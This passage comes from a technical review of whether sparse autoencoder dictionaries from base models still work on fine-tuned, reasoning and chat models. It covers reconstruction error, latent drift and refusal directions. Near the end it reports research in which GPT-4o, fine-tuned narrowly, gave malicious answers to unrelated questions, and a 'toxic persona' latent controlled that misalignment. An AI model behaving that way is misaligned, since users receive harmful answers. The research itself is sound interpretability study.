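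Anyone who already has a base dictionary can skip the cosine and test the dictionary directly by measuring its L0 and unexplained variance on a few thousand tokens. This test requires running only the fine-tuned model, and failures like those in Gemma 1 would be obvious. Weight distance is still useful for screening many public fine-tunes, because it requires no text or model runs.

### Experiments that control the amount or kind of change

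A fairer test of these predictors starts with one model and changes it in several ways. The best example is from Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026). In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, they trained a dictionary on the final output of the image encoder in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They then fine-tuned the encoder to classify images and applied the original dictionary to its new outputs. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs and equals 1 if the arrangements match.

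| Version of the model | CKA with the original | Unexplained variance (FVU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the output | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 |

Transfer gets worse as similarity falls, and ordinary fine-tuning is enough to make the dictionary useless, so sharing a pretraining run doesn't guarantee transfer. But training acts directly on the encoder's final output, so the closest comparison in a language model is the last layer, where transfer is also weakest. A dictionary at a middle layer may be much more likely to transfer.

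For language models, the controlled evidence is less complete. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned all the weights of the Gemma 3 1B chat model separately on four tasks. It used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries made for that chat model, so it tests further fine-tuning of a chat model. At layer 22 of 26, it compared the model's activations and the dictionary's latent activations before and after training.

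| Task | Training examples | Activation cosine | Latent cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The refusal model has the highest activation cosine, even though its latents changed much more than the tool-calling model's. On the sentence task, training on 2,000 examples instead of 400 also lowered the activation cosine only from 0.971 to 0.960, while the latent cosine fell from 0.740 to 0.557. Chopra did not measure reconstruction, so the dictionary may still have reconstructed the activations well with a different mix of latents. Even so, a dictionary's readings can change substantially when the activation cosine is 0.96.

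Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common form of partial fine-tuning that might be expected to disturb a dictionary less. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose scaled product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update to each matrix can have. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma 2 9B with the same instruction data and settings. From rank 4 to rank 32, the number of trained weights grew eightfold, but the average change in the activations at layer 38 rose only from 321 to 331. Rank is therefore a poor measure of how much an adapter changes a model.

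Prasanth K then passed the difference $x_f - x_b$ through the base dictionary. At every rank and layer, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself. But a base dictionary learns to reconstruct whole activations, and its decoder adds the same offset to every output, however small the input. That may be why the relative error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. The base and adapted activations were still very similar, with a CKA above 0.93. Prasanth K did not report how well the dictionary reconstructed the adapted activations. The adapters were also undertrained, since the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts. The experiment therefore does not show whether dictionaries transfer to LoRA models.

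Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, gives the clearest evidence against relying on weight distance. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes the weights by the least total distance possible for the number removed. Wanda also considers the size of each weight's inputs and removes weights that contribute little to the output. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained variance of a Gemma Scope dictionary rose from 0.267 to 0.369 under magnitude pruning, but only to 0.283 under Wanda. With 50% removed, it was 0.533 under magnitude pruning and 0.373 under Wanda. Magnitude pruning changed the weights less but damaged transfer more, because it removed weights that mattered more to the activations. Fine-tuning changes weights differently,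 but the same problem could arise when comparing two fine-tuned models.

Researchers could run the missing controlled test on Gemma 1 2B by averaging the base and chat weights, increasing the chat share in steps of 10%, and running the base dictionary on each mixture. The distance from the base weights would grow in proportion to the chat share, so the results would show whether transfer declines gradually or collapses at some point. Repeating the test on several other model pairs would show whether transfer fails at a similar distance or cosine.

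## Does transfer extend to models trained to reason?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, often thousands of tokens long, in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. There appears to be only one direct measurement of a base model's dictionary on such a model, and it was made with the reasoning switched off. Indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reuses directions the model already had, while distillation may add more new ones.

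### Reasoning training and a fair test

Developers train reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts math or code problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In distillation, a smaller model learns by supervised fine-tuning to predict chains of thought that a reasoning model wrote. DeepSeek produced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way, using 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1.

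Both methods could make a base dictionary less accurate. One reason is that reasoning models write long responses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes about 4,000 tokens per problem on the MATH500 benchmark and 13,000 on the harder AIME25. The Llama Scope dictionaries had 12% more error towards the end of 8,192-token documents, even without a change of model. Reasoning models also have habits that are rare in web text, such as backtracking, where the model writes "Wait" and abandons its current approach. Training on so many long responses could also change the weights more than ordinary chat fine-tuning does.

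A fair test would repeat Galichin and colleagues' experiment with chains of thought instead of conversations. It would run the base dictionary on the base model and the reasoning model, and a native dictionary on the reasoning model, using the same chains of thought each time. Also running the base dictionary on the base model with web text would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights.

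The base dictionary must also come from the model that was directly fine-tuned. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B with further training on mathematics. Two rounds of training would therefore separate it from a dictionary trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the same problem that made the test on the Python version of Gemma hard to interpret. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is simpler to test because it was fine-tuned directly from Llama-3.1-8B.

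### The closest direct measurement

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, refuses or invents an answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kazei applied a dictionary from Qwen-Scope, which covers the base versions of Qwen3 models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). At the last block, the dictionary explained 50% of the variance. The reported cosine similarity, presumably between the activations and their reconstructions, was 0.72.

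That score is poor, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. Kazei turned thinking mode off and had no native dictionary for comparison. Base dictionaries also did worst at the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Dream-7B. The study focuses on the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template in Qwen3's format. If the score comes from that position, it measures performance on a kind of token that is rare in base dictionaries' training data.

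Pushing the model's activations along one latent's direction still made the opening of a refusal the most likely next token on all 30 questions tested, all of which the model had originally answered wrongly. So a base dictionary can miss half the variance and still contain a direction that controls the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

Existing dictionaries allow better tests. *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, from OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, contains three versions of dictionaries for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Going by their names, one was trained on 800 million tokens of general text from SlimPajama, one on 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and one on 400 million of each. The base Llama Scope dictionaries were also trained on SlimPajama, so comparing them with the SlimPajama-only version would come close to isolating the effect of the change in weights. Comparing the three versions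 with each other would show how much the training text matters. The repository includes neither comparison. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) likewise lists comparing models before and after reinforcement learning as future research.

The effect of the text could also be measured on a single model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained one dictionary on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chains of thought and another on its direct answers, both at layer 13. Testing each dictionary on the other's text would show how much accuracy is lost when only the style of response changes. The comparison would be imperfect because the first dictionary was trained on 108 million tokens and the second on 65 million.

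### New dictionaries don't show that old ones failed

Researchers often train a new dictionary for a reasoning model without first testing an existing one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two dictionaries for layer 37 of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The company's report, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), includes no test of a dictionary from R1's base model.

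Goodfire did find that R1 responds unusually to steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Goodfire usually steers other models from the first token of the response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model processes this opening like part of the prompt. When Goodfire steered too strongly with some latents, R1 also went back to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent.

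Goodfire had not investigated these early observations systematically. They concern how R1 responds to its own dictionary's directions, and R1 could respond this way even if it had inherited every one of those directions from its base model. One finding does matter for transfer, though, because Goodfire saw attention sinks with unusually large activations near the end of the "Okay, so…" opening, whereas they normally appear at the very start of a response. In the Qwen1.5 chat model, outliers at new positions accompanied a severe failure of the base dictionary, so a transfer test on R1 should filter outliers by activation norm rather than position.

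*Resa*, by Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), seems at first to compare old and new dictionaries directly. They inserted a frozen dictionary into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained small adapters to keep its predictions as close as possible to the original model's, and then removed the dictionary. The resulting models scored higher on reasoning benchmarks than the original, which averaged 41.2%.

| Dictionary used during training | Average score on six benchmarks |
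|---|---|
| Ready-made | 44.99% |
| Ready-made, then fine-tuned | 47.28% |
| Trained from scratch | 47.36% |

But the ready-made dictionary was trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that received it. The other two were trained on a version of that model with additional reinforcement learning, using the experiment's question-and-answer data. The comparison therefore does not test dictionaries from a base model, and Wang and colleagues did not report reconstruction quality.

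The differences are also too small to rank the dictionaries. The fine-tuned dictionary's whole advantage over the ready-made one comes from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. It led to three more correct answers on each, which adds 3.3 points to the six-benchmark average, more than the total gap of 2.3. The ready-made dictionary led to higher scores on three of the other four benchmarks. When the researchers fine-tuned the dictionary on other checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run, the average ranged from 44.4% to 49.5% with no steady trend.

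### What reinforcement learning changes

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve mathematics problems. They trained a single dictionary on activations pooled from the original model and its later checkpoints. This method can show which directions became more active, but it can't test transfer, because the dictionary learned from both the old model and the new ones.

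Only about ten latents changed substantially over 13 checkpoints. The largest change in a latent's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The latents that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Some of the latents that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem.

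Adding the strengthened directions to the original model reproduced much of the effect of training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share that were correct regardless of format changed only modestly. In this experiment, short reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly, using directions to which the original model already responded. This is encouraging for dictionary reuse, but short training is a mild test. When Du and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

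Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reinforcement learning with distillation. For each of nine reasoning models, they sorted the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they optimised a vector to add to the base model's activations, which made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

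Venhoff and colleagues then let the base model solve problems. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of the reasoning model | Models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
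| Reinforcement learning | 4 | About 76% |
| Distillation from R1 | 4 | 11% |
| Distillation-style fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1 (QwQ-32B) | About 20% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. The contrast also holds at 32 billion parameters, where all three kinds of model start from Qwen2.5-32B, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain it there.

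If the conclusion is right, base dictionaries should transfer better to models trained by reinforcement learning than to distilled ones. However, the vectors were optimised to change the output, not taken from a base dictionary. Their success shows that the base model's later layers respond to these directions, but not that the base model's activations normally contain them. A base dictionary can learn only directions that occur in those activations.

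The numbers also depend heavily on the method. An earlier version of the paper reported closing 91% of the gap for QwQ-32B on MATH500. It also included a control that replaced the category vectors with random ones but kept a general vector for the style of reasoning text. The base model solved 63.4% of the problems, the full method 84.4%, and the control 77.2%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the specific category vectors. Repeating this control for the newer reinforcement learning results would be useful, since the case that the base model already had these abilities rests on those results.

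### Old and new directions in distilled models

Despite the low figure for distilled models, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction for backtracking that R1-Distill-Llama-8B shares with its parent, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same chains of thought and recorded the activations at layer 10. To get a vector for each model, they averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted its overall average.

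Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack about as often as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the direction already existed in the base model, and distillation gave it a new effect. This fits the feature drift hypothesis in that the feature predates distillation, but a label based on the base model's behaviour would not mention backtracking.

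The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so the base model's vector accounts for about 55% of the squared length of the distilled model's vector. The remaining 45% could be noise in the averages or something that distillation added. The direction is also active on many tokens and doesn't reliably indicate when the model will backtrack. Training a sparse dictionary favors latents that are rarely active, so this direction may not get a latent of its own. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and describe their result mainly as an existence proof.

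Hu and colleagues studied what distillation added to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by comparing it with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They kept the distilled model's attention layers but replaced its MLPs with the base model's. Alongside each MLP they trained a transcoder adapter, a small sparse network that supplies the difference between the base MLP's output and the distilled one's. The adapters have about 229,000 features in total. In a sample of 7,000, a language model judged that 48% concerned ordinary language, 37% technical subjects, and only 8.6% reasoning behaviour.

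They traced hesitation to 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total. Of these, 4,812 promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", while 811 fire at fixed positions in the chat template. Removing or adding the two groups changed how often the model wrote "wait".

| Adapter features in use | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except those promoting hesitation words | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
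| Only the template features | 0.2 |
| Only those promoting hesitation words | 1.5 |
| Only both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also cut response length by more than half. Accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks, AIME25, from 26% to 20%.

The 2.4% is not the share of directions that a base dictionary would miss. Every adapter feature is a new computation, but it may read from and write to directions the base model already uses. For example, a feature that promotes "Wait" could use the base model's output direction for that word. When Hu and colleagues traced individual predictions of "Wait", the features promoting it drew mostly on the base model's representations and, apart from the template features, hardly at all on other adapter features. This supports reuse of existing directions, at least for hesitation. However, the adapters leave out changes to attention, so they can't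 be used to estimate how much of the residual stream is new. The template features are another reason not to mask template tokens when testing transfer.

The best evidence for new directions comes from crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once. Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and a feature whose vector is close to zero in one model appears to be exclusive to the other. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) found features for self-reflection and verification that seemed to exist only in distilled models. The closest match in the base model appeared to respond only to the word "wait".

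Troitskii and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the base and reasoning models shared most crosscoder features. However, they found more reasoning-only features among those that made "wait" less likely. These were linked to restarting or ending a line of thought.

Crosscoders can exaggerate such differences. Training penalises the length of a feature's decoder direction in each model, so it can shrink that length to zero in one model even when both models have the feature. To check for this, one could splice a base dictionary into the distilled model at the tokens where an apparently new feature fires and measure how much of the feature's direction the reconstruction keeps. If most of the direction remains, the base dictionary can already represent the feature, perhaps as a combination of several latents.

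### Do dictionaries find reasoning features at all?

All of this assumes that researchers can recognise a reasoning feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that the usual method can identify one. It selects latents that are much more active on chains of thought than on other text, but chains of thought also contain characteristic words and phrases, which could activate those latents on their own.

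For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, and in the main experiments the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a dictionary trained on that model, 77% of the latents responded on one dataset and 59% on the other.

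For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 latents passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The standard is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a latent that tracks reasoning imperfectly could easily fail. Ma and colleagues point out that information about reasoning could also be spread over many latents. Their result therefore shows that a difference in activity is poor evidence that a single latent represents reasoning, but not that dictionaries miss reasoning altogether.

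This weakens both the evidence that base latents transfer and the evidence that reasoning models learn new ones. If a base latent fires whenever a reasoning model writes "Wait", the model may have inherited only a detector for that word. A latent that appears only in a reasoning model's own dictionary may respond to a stock phrase that was too rare in web text for the base dictionary to learn. The steering and ablation results of Ward and Hu are less affected because they measure how a direction changes the model's output, although counting "wait" is only a rough measure of backtracking.

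Splicing a base dictionary into a reasoning model while it solves problems would test transfer without labels. The test should compare the model's final accuracy with that of the untouched model and of the same model with a native dictionary. Measuring loss on existing text wouldn't be enough, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Errors too rare to matter much in a short chat reply have many more chances to derail a 13,000-token chain of thought, though a model that checks its work may recover from them.

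## Do latents keep their meaning after fine-tuning?

Researchers who reuse a base dictionary usually reuse its labels too. If a latent fired on mentions of weapons in the base model, they interpret it the same way in the chat model. Good reconstruction shows only that the active latents add up to roughly the right vector, not that their labels still apply. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to use its weapons direction at the end of every request it is about to decline, whatever the subject. The base dictionary would reconstruct those activations well by firing the weapons latent, and anyone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the user had mentioned weapons.

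A latent's meaning covers both the inputs that make it fire and the effect of its direction on the model's output. Fine-tuning can change either without hurting reconstruction. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on changes to its output. The original dictionary worked almost as well as before, but they note that individual features could still change.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful latents. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than dictionaries for base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

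### Comparing latents one at a time

The most direct check is to run both models on the same text and see whether each latent fires on the same tokens. Kutsyk and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B and its mathematics version, MetaMath, and for Gemma 1 2B and its Python version. For each pair, they sampled 1,000 latents whose firing rates were between one in 100,000 tokens and one in ten, and correlated each latent's activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned one.

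| | Mistral-7B and MetaMath | Gemma 1 2B and its Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations | 0.958 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of the latents' firing rates (log scale) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Mean similarity of effects on output tokens | 0.9996 | 0.952 |

In Mistral, most latents had correlations between 0.9 and 1, so they fired on nearly the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. In Gemma, where reconstruction had collapsed, about 10% of latents still had correlations above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that any of these that were interpretable in the base model probably still are, but they warn that the result could be noise. This is a real possibility for the rarest latents. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 is active on only two or three of the sample's roughly 256,000 tokens, so a single shared token could produce a high correlation.

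The general test text also limits the Mistral result. If a latent had taken on a new role in mathematical solutions, the text might contain too few examples to lower its correlation. Kutsyk and colleagues did not examine by hand what the latents responded to.

They looked separately at dead latents, which never fire on the sample, and at the many that came back to life in the Python version of Gemma. They considered this revival fairly harmless because the highest activation among 100 revived latents was only 1.1. Their error measure suggests, however, that these latents fire quite often. It takes the base-10 logarithm of each activation, with $10^{-10}$ standing in for zero, and averages the absolute differences between the two models:

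$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\log_{10} a_f(t) - \log_{10} a_b(t)\right|$$

Here $a_b(t)$ and $a_f(t)$ are the latent's activations on token $t$ in the base and fine-tuned models, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A revived latent has an error of zero on tokens where it does not fire and about 9 or 10 where it fires with an activation between 0.1 and 1. The mean error of 0.025 in Gemma therefore corresponds to firing on about one token in 400. This is close to the base model's average of about one token in 300 per latent, since 54 of its 16,384 latents fire on a typical token. In Mistral, the mean error of 0.0003 corresponds to firing on about one token in 30,000.

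Revived latents are weak in both models, but in Gemma they fire about as often as ordinary ones. A list of the active latents on a token that ignores their strength would include many with no meaningful label. Only two sampled Gemma latents went from active to dead. By the same calculation, one of them had fired on roughly 30% of the base model's tokens.

### Why the similar effects on output prove little

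The last row of the table seems to show that latents kept their effects even in Gemma. To calculate it, Kutsyk and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the model's output matrix $U$, which gives the direction's immediate effect on the score of every possible next token. They then correlated the results for the two models:

$$\text{similarity}_i = \text{corr}\left(U_b\, d_i,\; U_f\, d_i\right)$$

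Both sides use the same dictionary direction $d_i$, so only the output matrix can differ, and the score mostly measures how much fine-tuning changed that matrix. Kutsyk and colleagues realised this soon after publishing and added a correction, in which they explained that a feature might have survived but changed direction, which the similarity score couldn't detect.

The calculation also skips the layers between the dictionary and the output, though a middle-layer feature may affect the output mostly through those layers. Steering tests this influence better because its effect passes through them.

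### Matching two separate dictionaries

Another approach is to train one dictionary on each model and look for pairs of latents with similar activations. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) did this with a small model called BabyPython and two fine-tuned versions, one for the programming language Lua and one for children's stories. Only 959 of BabyPython's latents, a minority, had a sufficiently close match in either fine-tuned model.

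That is weaker evidence against stable meaning than it sounds, because separately trained dictionaries differ even when the model is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same model and data but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. A missing match can therefore result from dictionary training rather than fine-tuning. Training two dictionaries on BabyPython would have shown how many matches to expect without fine-tuning. Applying a single dictionary to both models avoids the problem.

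### Feature drift and the Explained Ratio

Galichin and colleagues used a single dictionary in this way to test their hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate. They ran their six pairs of models on 10 million tokens of SlimPajama, rescaled the activations to a common size, and kept only the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations had cosine similarity below 0.9. They argue that similar activations can't fully explain transfer, since base dictionaries reconstruct chat activations well overall.

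Their first measure, the Explained Ratio, is the one that limited how far a base dictionary could pull activations back towards the base model. It divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation $x_c$ by the squared distance between $x_c$ and the base activation $x_b$. Galichin and colleagues interpret values below 1 as evidence that the dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Let the first coordinate stand for content that both models represent, the second for content that only the base model represents on this token, and the third for content that only the chat model represents:

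$$x_b = (8, 6, 0) \qquad x_c = (8, 0, 6)$$

Suppose the base dictionary has no direction for the third coordinate and returns $\hat{x}_c = (8, 0, 0)$. Its squared error is $6^2 = 36$, and the squared distance between the models is $6^2 + 6^2 = 72$, so the Explained Ratio is 0.5. The dictionary misses everything new in the chat model but still scores well below 1, because it correctly leaves out the content that the chat model dropped. The reported range of 0.3 to 0.7 includes 0.5, so the ratio can't distinguish reused features from new ones.

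The selection of tokens also makes low values easier to reach. Both vectors in the example have a squared length of 100. Suppose a dictionary captures fine-tuning's changes perfectly but has a squared error of 15 on every token. If the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared distance between them is 2, and the ratio of error to distance is 7.5. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance is 40 and the ratio is 0.38. The same dictionary would appear to fail on the first token and succeed on the second. It would be more informative to subtract the dictionary's error on the base model's activation for the same token, which leaves only the error added by fine-tuning.

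### The Intersection Ratio and its missing baseline

The second measure is the overlap between the sets of latents that fire in the two models. If $A_b$ and $A_c$ are the latents active on a token in the base and chat models, then

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|A_b \cap A_c|}{|A_b \cup A_c|}$$

For example, if latents 2, 5, 9 and 14 fire in the base model and latents 5, 9, 20 and 31 fire in the chat model, two of the six distinct latents fire in both, so the ratio is 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since these dictionaries always activate 100 latents, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them on the selected tokens.

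Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio could mean either that the dictionary represents the chat activation badly or that fine-tuning has reallocated features. They rule out the first explanation because average reconstruction is only a little worse in the chat model. But they averaged reconstruction over all tokens and measured overlap only on the most changed ones. If unexplained variance rose by 20 percentage points on 15% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by 3 points, which is about the increase they reported for the chat model.

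A low overlap also needs a baseline, because the set of active latents can change substantially within a single model. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put a noun in a short sentence, then added up to five adjectives before it and recorded which latents fired on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should mostly stay active. Instead, 20 to 60% of them typically switched off. If equally many new ones switched on and $q$ is the share that switched off, then

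$$\text{IR} = \frac{1 - q}{1 + q}$$

which gives values from 0.67 down to 0.25. Much of the overlap range that Galichin and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning can therefore arise from adding a few adjectives.

The comparison isn't exact. Bolik and colleagues reported their main results for a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, although larger models showed similar trends. They also changed the text, while Galichin and colleagues kept it the same and changed the weights. Bolik and colleagues also excluded TopK dictionaries, which should be even less stable when adjectives are added because every latent that switches on forces another off.

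Many of these switches seem marginal. Among the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had encoder values near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. The Intersection Ratio gives a latent that barely crosses its threshold the same weight as the strongest latent on the token, so such switches can lower the ratio a lot without changing the reconstruction much.

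Measures of strength can lead to a different conclusion. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the large shifts in activation at layer 25 were concentrated in a small subset of latents. Still, Chopra found in Gemma 3 1B that strengths can shift noticeably even when activations barely change.

The set of active latents can also change systematically without any fine-tuning. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) rewrote 1,000 prompts in several ways and tracked the latents in 27 dictionaries for eight models. In all 27 dictionaries, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper produced stronger recurring changes than small edits to words or punctuation did. The latents they selected for consistent changes moved in the expected direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for random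 latents from the same pool. So a consistent change in which latents fire is not alone evidence that fine-tuning gave them new roles.

A suitable baseline would shift the base model's activations by the same amount as fine-tuning did and measure how many latents stay active. The shifts could be random or come from the same token in a slightly different context. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a related control for rare latents in TopK dictionaries. It compares how often a latent stays active on a paraphrase with how often it fires on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. If far fewer latents stayed active after fine-tuning than after an equally large shift within the base model, the case for feature drift would be much stronger.

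### Do old latents explain refusal?

Galichin and colleagues also tested feature drift on one behaviour, how chat models refuse harmful requests. They computed the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the chat model's average layer 15 activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then measured how well a base dictionary could reconstruct this direction from a few latents.

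They selected latents that fired much more on harmful than on harmless requests, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They then combined the selected latents' decoder directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The error is the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the combination misses.

| Number of latents | Cosine, chosen on base model | Error | Cosine, chosen on chat model | Error |
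|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.987 | 0.30 | 0.912 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.902 | 0.44 | 0.811 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.882 | 0.51 | 0.738 |

The two sets of 64 latents have only five in common. Adding or removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's set strongly changed how often the chat model refused, while the direction rebuilt from the base model's set had much weaker effects. For example, adding the direction from the chat model's set made the chat model refuse about half of a sample of harmless requests, compared with less than 5% for the direction from the base model's set. So the base dictionary contains directions that help control refusal, and harmful requests activate different latents in the chat model than in the base model.

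The difference between the two sets may not come entirely from fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template, but they gave the base model a plain format and read its activations at a newline. Mei and Ma's results show that a formatting wrapper alone can change which latents respond. Running the base model with the chat template would separate the effect of formatting from that of fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues also don't describe what the 64 latents respond to in ordinary base-model text, so it is unclear what meaning they drifted from.

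A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. This is far more than chance, since 64 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activations would capture less than 3%. But 74% remains unexplained, which is a lot if fine-tuning mainly reuses old features.

Some of the remainder could lie in existing latents outside the top 64, since the match was still improving as Galichin and colleagues added latents. Or the base model may have relevant directions that the dictionary never learned, because web text contains few requests that call for a refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda found evidence for this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, where they reconstructed the refusal direction of the Qwen1.5-0.5B chat model using dictionaries that differed in both model and training text. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations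 on conversations reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, so the training text mattered more for this task than whether the dictionary was trained on the fine-tuned model.

The same study shows that a dictionary's training text can matter a lot. Among dictionaries trained on the chat model, a single latent from the dictionary trained on conversations matched the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the dictionary trained on the Pile. So when the base dictionary learned only from web text, a large remainder is weak evidence of new structure and no evidence of reuse.

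Repeating the Gemma test with 64 latents from a native chat dictionary would help interpret the missing 74%. If the native dictionary also missed about that much, the shortfall would mostly reflect the limits of using 64 latents. If it missed much less, the next step would be to train a base dictionary on conversations and see whether it closed the gap.

### A persona latent in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, using a method that relied on latents keeping some of their meaning. When they trained GPT-4o to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance or health, the resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

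To find the cause, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model with 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They applied the dictionary to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models were two stages of training away from the base model.

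Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts and kept the top 1,000. They then added each one's direction to the original chat model and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, had related meanings in the different models:

- In the base model, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.
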